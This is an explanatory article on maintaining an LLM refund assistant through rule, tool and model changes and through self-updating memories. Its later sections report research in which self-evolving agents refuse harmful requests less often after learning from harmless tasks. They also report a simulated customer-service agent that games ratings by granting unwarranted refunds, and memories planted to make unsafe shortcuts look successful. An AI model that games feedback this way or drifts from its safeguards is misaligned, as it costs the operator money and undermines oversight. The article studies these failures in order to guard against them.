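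Silent changes show up in the values that tools return. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a live system in which a data source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so that 75 became 0.75. Every call still succeeded, but a monitoring agent detected the change because the system logged each tool's inputs and outputs, and the usual range of values had shifted. The shop could have caught the change to pence this way. A simpler check is to look up a dummy order every hour and confirm that the price of its £10 item is still returned as 10.00.

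### Dated rules, and the places where old ones remain

For a planned rule change, the shop's main protection is the table of rules with start and end dates, which code inserts into the prompt. Someone has to enter each rule before its start date and decide which rule covers an order placed before the change. Finance could agree not to announce a new rule until it is in the table and its tests pass.

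The old rule can remain elsewhere in the prompt. A worked example in which a customer gets a refund for a kettle returned after 26 days will contradict the new row. The shop can tag every example with the rule it depends on, so that code removes it when the rule expires. The same applies to model judges, staff guides and tool descriptions.

Agents often fail even when given the right rule, so code should also check the proposed action where it can. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested this in simulated airline and retail service. The median check took less than a millisecond, and when agents broke a rule, enforcement improved compliance without reducing task success. The airline checks partly depended on what the customer said, such as the reason for cancelling. The refund assistant has the same limit wherever a rule depends on the customer's reason.

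### Tests tied to each rule

A kettle that arrived three days ago can be refunded under both the 30-day and the 14-day rule, so testing with it can't show which rule is being applied. A kettle that arrived 20 days ago can show this, because only the 30-day rule allows the refund. The shop should also test days 14 and 15, in case someone has written "less than" where the rule means "up to". Devanathan and colleagues use similar pairs, such as flight delays of 179 and 180 minutes.

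Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how much one such case is worth. They studied 60 documented changes to the programming languages Python and JavaScript and the SQLite database. Some of the changes are silent. For example, Python's addition became more accurate, so new totals no longer match those already stored in a ledger. For each task, they built a menu of possible repairs and ran every one, including the wrong ones. They then checked which wrong repairs would pass a test before release:

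| Test inputs | Wrong repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% |
| Typical inputs plus one case written from the release note | 6.5% |
| Typical inputs plus up to three cases that a model wrote from the note | 7.0% |

The extra cases didn't block any additional correct repairs. They were less effective against wrong repairs chosen to match the old program on typical inputs, and 16.8% of those repairs still passed the test with one extra case. When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a menu, the case from the release note cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna, the stronger model, made few mistakes, but they were harder to catch.

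A model can therefore draft test cases from the finance department's announcement at little cost, but the shop should be careful about letting it discard any. When Chen and colleagues kept only the cases where the model marked the old behaviour as still required, 15.7% of wrong repairs passed, because the model tended to mislabel the cases that exposed the change.

In that study, the old program supplied the right answers because the task had not changed. After a rule change, the old answers are wrong, so a clerk has to supply new ones, which takes a few minutes for two or three cases per rule. The shop should also rerun the tests for its other rules, because changing one rule can break another.

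### Repairing calls and tracking descriptions

When a tool call fails its checks, the program can send the error and the current description back to the model and ask it to try again. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that this repaired 52 of the 67 broken calls without breaking any correct ones. On one benchmark, a retry with the error report raised the score from 59.0% to 79.5%, while a plain retry raised it only to 61.0%. The repairs used 33% to 47% more tokens, and in one test they added about 3.5 seconds per case on average. For the shop, that is cheaper than sending every case to a clerk while someone fixes the prompt.

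Repair can't help when a tool changes but calls to it still look valid. For those changes, code can compare each tool's description with the previous day's and rerun the tests if a word has changed. The train-ticket case shows why this is worth doing even when an edit seems only to add a helpful hint.

Renaming a tool can also separate it from the records of its past use. *TabAgent* (2026) tests a small classifier that picks a shortlist of tools, partly from such records. Renaming the tools lowered the classifier's score by 24 to 43 points when the records were lost, and by almost nothing when they carried over to the new names. A team that uses such a shortlist should keep a list that matches old names to new ones. Prompts that store notes about tools have a related problem, because the notes can become outdated.

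### Searching for a prompt that survives a change in the mix

An ordinary optimiser picks the prompt with the highest average on one mix of cases. A robust search picks the prompt whose score is best under the worst mix it considers plausible:

$$\max_{v} \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m) \sim Q}\big[\text{score of prompt } v \text{ on } (x,m)\big].$$

$\mathcal{U}$ is the set of plausible mixes. In the earlier Christmas example, an ordinary search picked prompt A, which did better on the mix before the holiday. A robust search that also considers the mix after the holiday compares each prompt's worst score across the two mixes, 0.775 for A and 0.815 for B, and picks B. With B, the shop loses two points before Christmas and gains four afterwards.

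Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, builds this rule into a search that works in five steps:

1. An open model turns a short list of numbers into a written instruction.
2. The task model tries the instruction, and code scores it.
3. A statistical model predicts how other lists of numbers would score on each task, and how uncertain each prediction is.
4. The search finds the mix of tasks, within a fixed distance of a reference mix, on which a candidate's predicted scores are worst.
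5. It tries the candidates with the best predicted score on their worst mix, and repeats.

The paper's abstract reports that accuracy on rewriting text in a formal style rose from 61.3% to between 85% and 90%, but its detailed table gives a rise from 63% to 68% on that task. Over all 32 tasks, the average rose from 71.9% to 75.6%, with 18 tasks better, eight unchanged and six worse. The tables that should compare the methods under shifted conditions are mostly blank, so there is little evidence that the search achieves its purpose. Li also used ChatGPT and Vicuna, which are now old models.

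The principle is sound even if the evidence for this version is weak, and a team can use it without a special optimiser. The shop can score each finished candidate prompt separately on every category of message, work out its average under several plausible mixes, and choose the prompt whose lowest average is highest. This takes no extra rollouts, though each category needs enough cases to give a reliable score. The mixes also shouldn't be too extreme. If they include a month with nothing but damage claims, the search will pick a prompt that suits that month but does worse in all the others.

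Robust search is no help with a new rule. However the optimiser weights the old cases, their answers still follow the 30-day limit.

### When to run the optimiser again

When an alarm goes off, someone should read the failures first, since an out-of-date rule and a changed tool need different fixes. Running the optimiser on such failures could add a workaround for a temporary fault to the prompt. After the change to pence, for instance, the optimiser might add "divide prices by 100", which would turn a £34 refund into 34p once the warehouse corrected its system.

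A lasting change in the mix is a better reason. Raising accuracy on damage claims from 70% to 75% raises overall accuracy by half a percentage point when they make up 10% of messages, and by two points when they make up 40%. At the shop's volume, those gains are worth £300 and £1,200 a day. The higher share also makes the work easier, because a random sample of 100 cases contains about 40 damage claims instead of 10.

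But labelling new cases, running the search and reviewing the winning prompt may take a couple of weeks, and the courier might have stopped dropping parcels by then. It is reasonable to start a search after two weekly alarms in a row, if most of the failures are due to instructions that a better prompt could fix. The shop can send damage claims to clerks in the meantime. It should test the new prompt on the old mix of cases as well as the new one, since the old mix may come back.

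## When the provider replaces the model

A new model can affect all of the shop's cases, because it may respond differently to any line of the prompt, while a new courier or a shorter return period affects only some of them. The shop rents its model, so it can delay the change only until the provider switches off the old version.

### Version names and shutdown dates

A program specifies a model by name. A pinned name, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", refers to one fixed version, while a floating name, such as "gpt-5", refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends. The model behind a floating name can therefore change while the program's code stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counted ten documented releases behind the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months. All nine providers it reviewed offer versioned names, but only two publish a list showing which version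 each floating name currently refers to.

A pinned model name works until the provider retires that version. The provider first announces the retirement, which is called deprecation, and requests fail after the shutdown date. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Retirement dates can also differ between hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

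### Most developers move after the shutdown

To find out how developers cope with shutdowns, Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program) that mention a retired model alongside words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search returned 22,555 commits from 2024 to September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those involved models that had already been shut down.

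Two people then independently labelled 300 of the matched commits. They agreed that only 62% were genuine moves away from a retired model. Many of the rest updated documentation or lists of models. False matches were more common before shutdown than after, so Kim reweighted the results to correct for them. This raised the estimated share of migrations made after shutdown from 72% to 82%, with a 95% interval of 79% to 84%.

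Kim's abstract describes these migrations as coming after the application had started failing, which overstates the finding. Among the genuine migrations made after shutdown, 40% repaired a live failure, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a breakage, and 14% tidied up lists. Clear cases of late repair therefore make up about a third of all migrations (0.82 × 0.40), though some developers may have fixed a failure without mentioning it. The study covers only open-source projects whose commits name the old model, so it can't show how companies with private code behave, and it misses projects that nobody repaired.

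Longer notice seems to help. For three Claude models retired with 60 to 76 days' notice, at least 86% of migrations came after shutdown, compared with 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by 61% to 65%. But the Assistants API is the only case with a firm one-year notice, and moving off it means rewriting code, which may encourage developers to plan ahead. With six months' notice, 97% of migrations from gpt-4-vision-preview were still late.

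In 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%), the failure had been silent because the code caught the error from the missing model and returned something plausible instead. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The refund assistant would do similar damage if its error handler returned "refuse".

The edits are usually small. The median migration added six lines in programs that only send prompts, and 693 in programs with a fine-tuned model, because the old training doesn't carry over to a new base model. The larger figure comes from 62 commits and may be too high. The six-line figure also doesn't show how much work a migration took, since only 4.5% of the commit messages mention an evaluation or regression tests.

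### Why an old prompt can fail on a stronger model

A prompt refined on one model depends on that model's behaviour, including how it handles cases the prompt doesn't cover. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio, a company whose software turns business questions into database queries, had to change models twice. Tursio built the software on GPT-4-32k in 2023, but OpenAI retired that model and then its replacement, GPT-4.5-preview.

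The original prompts were short, and GPT-4-32k filled in what they left out. GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally. Given a question about the "last three months", it omitted the instruction to sort the results because the prompt didn't specify one. GPT-4.5-preview had similar problems and also added remarks that Tursio's code couldn't parse. The original prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

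A 2% failure rate can matter a great deal in a program that makes many model calls. Tursio's software makes 33 model calls per question on average. If each call failed independently 2% of the time, about half of all questions would involve at least one failure.

The refund assistant's prompt has a similar weak point in its instruction to escalate if "the message supports two readings". The old model may have escalated only messages that were really ambiguous, while a more literal one might escalate every message that somebody could conceivably misread.

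Tursio's team drew 110 questions from customers' workloads, in three levels of difficulty, and settled on this procedure:

1. Run the questions on the new model and find the failures.
2. Rewrite the prompts behind those failures.
3. Use the provider's prompting guide to decide what to change.
4. Repeat until every question passes.
5. Run the existing regression tests. If any fail, add similar questions to the set and start again.

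The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues report that the procedure cuts this to a couple of weeks. Some of that saving would probably have come with experience anyway. Still, a two-week migration fits within Anthropic's minimum notice, while a two-month one would use all of it. The team revised the new prompts until they passed every test on GPT-4.1, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how they would perform on new questions.

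### Do optimised prompts transfer?

An optimiser fits a prompt to one model more closely than most people would, so its gains might not carry over to another model. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the task of separating overlapping conversations in a busy chat room. They adapted GEPA to improve the instructions, the layout of the chat messages, or both, for Qwen3.5-9B. Improving the layout raised the score on all four versions of the task. The best system scored 68.7, compared with 57.5 for the best handwritten prompt.

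Takada and colleagues then ran the same systems on Gemma-4-12B-it without further changes. Most systems with an optimised layout did worse than the starting prompt. The optimised instructions still helped in all three versions of the task where the optimiser had changed them. Advice about the task may carry over to a new model better than a layout that happens to suit the old one. However, they ran each optimisation only once, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

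Other results are mixed but more often good than bad. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), moving an optimised prompt to another model raised the score on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 cases, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two. A prompt optimised for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.5% to 17.6%. *Simplicity is Enough* reports that prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 mini did about as well on Qwen3.5-9B as prompts optimised on Qwen, although the Qwen prompts scored higher on two tests. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), by contrast, prompts that GEPA optimised for DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than handwritten ones.

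A prompt shortened for one model may fail on its replacement. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut worked examples down to the parts that one model needed, then tried the results on five others. Most still worked, but one prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five. If the shop deleted lines that the old model didn't need, it should keep them on file and try them again with the new one.

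### Changes that nobody announced

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it followed requests to reason in steps less often. GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. The versions were dated separately, so a developer using a pinned name could have stayed on the March version for a while, but anyone using the floating name was moved to the June version automatically.

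Pinning doesn't rule out every change, because a provider can alter the hardware, numerical precision or safety filters around a fixed model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities always vary slightly, so they flagged only large, sudden shifts in the average.

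The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected models whose weights are public. The method can't show what changed or whether answers got worse. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

Companies have sometimes explained such changes afterwards. In 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran three times with a system prompt that should not have gone live. According to public posts that Chauvin and colleagues cite, rogue employees caused two of the incidents and a bad update caused the third. A business that supplies its own system prompt might have avoided these faults, but not a similar mistake in the model or the serving software.

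Hourly checks of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the necessary probabilities. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead monitors the ordinary text that a model returns for a fixed set of prompts. The shop could do something similar by running the same 50 old cases every night, keeping the rules, order records and prompt unchanged. A jump in the number of changed answers would suggest that the model or its host was the cause. At the token price assumed earlier, each night's run would cost 15p.

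### Moving the refund assistant

The shop should start with an inventory of everything that depends on the old model. In Kim's data, 94% of migrations required edits to source code, and 26% involved changing the model's name in three or more files. The inventory should cover both modules, the model judge, the optimiser's reflection model and any adapter, with a shutdown date and an owner for each. If the model's name is kept in one settings file, an automatic check can alert the shop well before the shutdown date. The shop shouldn't replace the judge and the task model at the same time, because it couldn't tell which one had changed the score.

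The shop can rule out some replacements quickly by checking their output format. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint rejected two models that couldn't reliably produce the required XML. Qwen3-32B had the same fault until a few correctly formatted examples were added to the prompt, and it became the main replacement. Verint also counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, as the shop does with escalations.

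The next step is to compare the old and new models case by case. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 public test items 50 times each on three OpenAI models. They counted an item as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant.

| Upgrade and test | Change in average, in points | Items improved | Items worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
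| **GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5** | | | |
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Olympiad maths | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| **GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol** | | | |
| Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Olympiad maths | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even the upgrades that raised the average score gave reliably worse results on some items. Xu and Wu chose tests that these models sometimes fail, so an easier workload would probably show fewer changes. The last row matters most for a program that reads JSON. When the marking ignored surface formatting, the 3.9-point fall shrank to 0.04, so the new model was mostly following the instructions, but in a format that strict software would reject.

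Running each case once isn't enough. Comparing a single run from each model showed a new failure on only 43% of the items that had reliably worsened, and half of the new failures it showed were on items that hadn't reliably worsened. Running the shop's 150 validation cases ten times on each model takes 3,000 runs and costs about £9.

The shop should also record token use. According to Xu and Wu, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux acknowledged in July 2026 that the team had focused on average and median usage before launching GPT-5.6 Sol and had missed much heavier use in some cases. On the instruction-following test, median token use per request was 13% higher than on GPT-5.5, but the 95th percentile was 68% higher. An output limit based on the median could cut off many of the longest answers.

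Re-optimisation comes after someone has read the failures. It can help a lot if the new model has misunderstood the format. In *ESPO* (2026), Qwen3 scored only 15% on school maths problems because of such a misunderstanding. A fresh run of GEPA raised the score to 35.4%, and the paper's own optimiser, which first diagnoses types of error, raised it to 91.4%. Casey and colleagues had less to gain because their old prompt already worked well on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. MIPROv2 raised correctness by seven or eight points on their internal questions but not on HotpotQA, and its prompts led to more "I don't know" answers on both. These mixed results are another reason to keep the old prompt among the candidates.

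The shop should retest safety even if the new version scores well on refund decisions, because fine-tuning and compression can weaken refusals while leaving quality intact, and a new version may differ in the same way. The provider's published tests can't replace the shop's own. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine providers publish safety figures, but none lets an outsider confirm that the model it serves is the one it tested. Microsoft's Azure also adds content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't apply by default, so the shop should test on the exact host it plans to rent from. The tests should check whether the assistant protects other customers' orders, escalates when information is missing and ignores instructions hidden in messages.

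The shop also needs a fallback before it switches. Until the shutdown date, the old model with its old prompt can serve, so it is worth switching a few weeks early. After that, the shop needs a second model, preferably from another provider, with a prompt already tested on it. Clerks can't cover a long outage, because 2,000 messages a day at three minutes each would take 100 hours a day. Software that can switch between providers helps only if someone uses it in time. In Kim's data, 70% of migrations in projects that had such software still came after the shutdown.

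## Prompts and memories that update themselves in service

New couriers, rules and models change the refund assistant's work from outside. Some programs also change themselves, by saving a lesson after finishing a case and reading it when a similar case arrives. Self-updating context means instructions, notes or memories that the program rewrites during use, while the model's weights stay the same.

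Operators have good reasons to want prompts and memories that update in service. A prompt optimiser needs a set of scored cases and someone to start it, whereas a program that learns in service can use one day's experience the next day. Such a program works with a rented model, and people can read what it has stored. It can also pick up details that nobody thought to write down, such as an order system that returns two records when a customer pays in instalments.

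Most of these programs follow the same loop:

1. The program finishes a case and receives some feedback, such as an error message, a customer's rating or a clerk's correction.
2. A model reads the record of the case and writes a short lesson.
3. The program stores the lesson.
4. When a new case arrives, code puts all the stored lessons, or the most relevant ones, into the prompt.

An ordinary optimiser finishes before anyone uses its prompt, so a person can review the result first. A prompt that updates itself in service may change between one customer and the next, so an earlier review may not cover the version in use.

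### How Agentic Context Engineering works

The best-known method is ACE, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Agentic Context Engineering*. It keeps its lessons in a "playbook", a long list of separate items. For the refund assistant, an item might look like this:

```
[ref-017] helpful=4 harmful=0
If the customer reports wrong advice from our staff,
check the chat log before applying the deadline.
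```

The same model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task with the current playbook and marks which items helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the attempt and any feedback, and works out what to learn. The Curator turns those lessons into a few new or revised items. Ordinary code then adds the items to the playbook, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates.

ACE's itemised format is meant to prevent what Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. An earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, has a model rewrite all its notes at each update. In one run on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update the model shortened them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes. ACE never asks the model to reproduce the whole playbook, so a single overly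 short summary can't erase it.

These are the average AppWorld scores with DeepSeek-V3.1:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No added context | 42.4 |
| GEPA | 46.4 |
| ACE, learning before use, with correct answers | 59.4 |
| ACE, learning before use, without correct answers | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, learning in use | 51.9 |
| ACE, learning in use | 56.1 |
| ACE, learning in use after practice on training tasks | 59.5 |

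The paper's headline gain of 17.1 points comes from the last row, so it includes the earlier practice. ACE also needed fewer rollouts than GEPA, 357 against 1,434. Its playbooks are long, but providers charge less for text that repeats from call to call. In a test with GPT-5.1, this discount cut input token costs by 83%.

AppWorld gives clear feedback because code either runs or fails. Labelling figures in financial documents provides no such feedback. On that task, ACE's updates during use raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it was given the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% when it wasn't. Zhang and colleagues also note that some tasks need only short, general instructions. The refund assistant's task may be one of them, since its rules are already in a table.

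### The same procedure can help or harm

Later tests have been less favourable. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, ran ACE with three open models on AppWorld, online shopping and household tasks in a text game. They grew three playbooks for each of 11 combinations of model, task and feedback. Of the 11 playbooks grown first, one per combination, five helped, two made little difference and four lowered the score by more than 5 points.

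Whether a playbook helps can depend on luck. With one model on AppWorld, three playbooks built from the same tasks in different orders scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, compared with 78.4 without a playbook. The worst playbook in the study scored 69.6 points lower than using none.

ACE's own counters didn't show the damage. One harmful group of lessons included a rule that the agent must always give a concrete answer when it closes a task, but many AppWorld tasks should be closed without one. With rules like this in the prompt, the agent gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The Reflector had marked the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. The agent has to close every task, so the rule got credit whenever a task went well.

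Collecting lessons without merging or revising them can also hurt performance. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this approach helped at first, but later left the agent performing worse than one with no memory. Their method, Hippo, attempts each task several times, compares the attempts, and records a decision and the conditions in which it applies. It then merges the lesson with similar ones or replaces them. On a set of website tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.2% with no memory, 64.4% with ReasoningBank, an established memory system, and 72.9% with Hippo.

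So learning in service can still help a strong recent model, though this version needs several attempts at each task. The shop can't refund a real customer five times to compare attempts, so it would need a copy of the order system and a dummy payment tool.

### Fewer refusals after learning

Lessons can also make a model less cautious while improving its work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary software faults and distilling strategies from its attempts. With these strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

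In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in seven models. The agents learned only from harmless tasks, on working copies of websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful ones. The table shows how often the agents behaved unsafely before and after learning from a fixed set of tasks. The averages are worked out from the published results for each model.

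| Test | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful browser tasks | 37.0% → 50.0% | 17.0% → 23.0% | 47.1% → 59.0% |
| Other unsafe web tasks | 56.9% → 63.6% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 48.8% → 52.2% |
| Dangerous household tasks | 21.2% → 29.0% | 30.1% → 39.0% | 22.5% → 30.2% |

Every model got worse on every test. When the agents kept learning during use, unsafe behaviour rose early and stayed above its starting level in every model. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from about 52% to 55%. The rise was small, but there was no sign that more harmless experience would eventually reverse the increase in unsafe behaviour.

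### Why harmless lessons can do this

The content of the lessons caused most of the rise in GPT-4o's unsafe rate on the browser tasks, from 37% at the start to 51% with the lessons. To test whether a longer prompt was distracting the model from its safety training, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with an equally long expansion of the ordinary instructions, and the unsafe rate was 38%. Retrieving more lessons at once also made behaviour worse, though each lesson was harmless by itself.

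Their explanation is that the lessons describe how to complete tasks and contain almost nothing about when to stop. People who reviewed the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe mostly found two patterns. The agent either followed a general routine, such as "open, then place", or reused an action that is safe in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something.

In the remaining cases, the lessons had mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, so that it could complete a harmful task it had previously failed. This accounted for up to 39% of the changed cases in the household tests. Part of the measured decline therefore comes from the agent's greater competence rather than greater willingness, though the operator gets the harmful action either way.

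The choice of what to store can make the bias worse. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes "success-only recall", in which an agent remembers risky actions that worked but not those that failed. An agent that has stored only profitable high-risk investments will give over-optimistic advice about the next one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, adds that a sound lesson can become unsafe when a program applies it more widely than the original case justified.

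Learning can also make agents safer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, had agents edit their own instructions after two days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They then gave one agent's edited instructions to four models and tested them with web pages containing hidden malicious commands. All four models followed the commands less often than before, by 3 to 20 points. Many popular posts on the site were about security, which probably explains the improvement.

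### How good ratings become a refund rule

Suppose the refund assistant learns from customers' ratings. A customer asks to return a kettle well after the deadline, the assistant approves the £34 refund at once, and the customer gives it five stars. The assistant stores the lesson "Approving quickly earns good ratings." The lesson is true, but it omits that the deadline had passed and the shop shouldn't have paid the refund.

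Over 100 rated cases, the record might look like this:

| What the assistant did | Cases | Good ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly refunded | 70 | 63 |
| Correctly refused | 20 | 4 |
| Wrongly refunded | 8 | 8 |
| Wrongly refused | 2 | 0 |

If the program stores only cases with good ratings, it keeps 75, of which 71 are refunds. It stores all eight wrong refunds as successes and discards 16 of the 20 correct refusals. When the next late return arrives, nearly every similar case in memory will be an approval.

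Suppose the lesson leads the assistant to approve half of the requests it used to refuse correctly. In every 100 cases, ten correct refusals become wrong refunds. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, but if customers keep rating each outcome as before, the share of good ratings rises from 75% to 83%. At 2,000 messages a day, the shop makes 200 extra wrong refunds a day, which cost £6,000. Each new refund also adds another success to memory.

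Shao and colleagues saw much the same thing in a simulation. A customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and took a ten-question safety test every ten rounds. It remained stable until round 60, when its behaviour suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. This is reward hacking during deployment, without anyone rewriting the prompt or training the model. One simulated run can't show how often such collapses happen, but it does show that very little experience may be enough to cause one.

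Newer models have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues gave 11 of them memories designed to make a shortcut look successful, then tested them on ten cases in each of four fields. In customer service, ten of the models behaved unsafely in at most one of the ten cases without the memories, and in at least nine with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, with no unsafe responses in any field. Because the memories were designed to have this effect, the rates are a poor guide to what would happen in an ordinary shop, but they suggest that using a more capable model isn't enough protection.

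Biased ratings make matters worse over time. Xie and colleagues tested nine models with memories that mixed good and misleading advice, while a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and marked down cautious answers. By the third round, 87.8% of responses were unsafe, compared with 80.1% when there were no ratings. (The paper gives 71.6% for the first round with ratings, but its detailed results average about 75%, so the rise over the three rounds was nearer 12 points than 16.)

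For the shop, the first repair is to learn from a clerk's verdicts instead of ratings, because the verdicts depend on the rules and the order record. The lesson should also include its conditions: "If the order is inside the return period and the record is complete, approve without asking further questions." That keeps the useful part, which is speed, without encouraging the approval of late returns.

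### Rules the program cannot edit

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a memory selected for task success will gradually lose its safety entries, because they rarely help finish a task. The shop should therefore keep its privacy and refund rules out of the playbook, in text that only staff can change.

Fixed text is only a partial defence, however. Xie and colleagues added safety guidelines to the system prompt that told the models to examine retrieved memories critically. In the first round, the share of unsafe answers to questions fell from 76.2% to 55.5%. The guidelines had almost no effect on tasks with tools, where agents copied earlier workflows, including steps that passed on private details. With biased ratings, the unsafe rate on the questions had risen back to 69.6% by the third round.

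Warning agents about their memories also has limited effect. Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. When Liu and colleagues tried prompt warnings on the newer models, the ten affected models' average unsafe rate in customer service fell only from 98% to 88%, and two models became less safe in sales.

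When Zhao and colleagues added examples of refusals to the agents' memory, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. A refund assistant with many stored refusals might start turning down valid returns.

Letting the model correct its own memories helped in some settings. In Xie and colleagues' study, the nine models gave unsafe answers to about 38% of questions in the first round when they had a correction tool, half the original rate. They could also search the web on those questions, which may explain much of the drop. On the tool tasks, where they had only the correction tool, the unsafe rate fell from about 76% to 69%.

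A date check in the shop's code gives stronger protection, because it blocks late returns regardless of any lesson about ratings. But it can't judge a customer's reason, so the shop still has to control which lessons are added to the prompt.

### Approval and expiry dates

The simplest control is for a person to approve each lesson before the program uses it. If the assistant wrote one lesson per message, reviewing them at a minute each would take a clerk 33 hours a day. The shop can avoid this by taking lessons only from the 100 cases that clerks already label each week. Those would include seven or eight mistakes, and reviewing the lessons from them would take about half an hour a week.

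Reviewers are better at catching bad aims than at predicting side effects. A clerk would surely reject the lesson "Approving quickly earns good ratings", but a reviewer could easily have approved the rule about always giving an answer, which looked sensible. Code can help by rejecting any lesson that contains a customer's name, an order number or, as with optimised prompts, a number of days.

Expiry dates help remove lessons that were once right but are now outdated. The shop can tag lessons by rule or tool, as it does with worked examples, and remove them when that rule or tool changes. Other lessons could expire after three months unless a test shows that they still help. The experiments above didn't test expiry dates or staff approval, so the shop would have to measure their effects on its own cases.

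Some old lessons remain useful, so removing them all would be wasteful. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that protecting memories that had a reliable record cut the average loss of earlier skills from 2.3% to 0.7%. The record should come from test results, given how badly ACE's counters performed. *RIZZ* (2026) limits each lesson to the kind of task that produced it until there is evidence that it helps elsewhere. A lesson from damage claims, for example, would apply only to damage claims until then.

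### Testing lessons, and going back

Pham and colleagues developed a way to measure whether lessons help. They sort a playbook into eight blocks of related lessons, since a single lesson rarely has a visible effect. On each practice task, code includes or leaves out every block at random. If $z_j$ is 1 when block $j$ is in the prompt and 0 when it isn't, and $y$ is the score, the block's average effect is

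$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 0].$$

They keep the blocks with a positive estimated effect, up to a limit on length. They do this for three playbooks, then compare the shortened versions, the full versions and no playbook on fresh practice runs, and use whichever scores best. Across the 11 ACE settings, the results were:

| What the agent received | Average score |
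|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.4 |
| Whole playbook | 51.2 |
| Playbook cut down using ACE's own counters | 50.9 |
| Best whole playbook, or none | 66.1 |
| Best shortened or whole playbook, or none | 67.2 |

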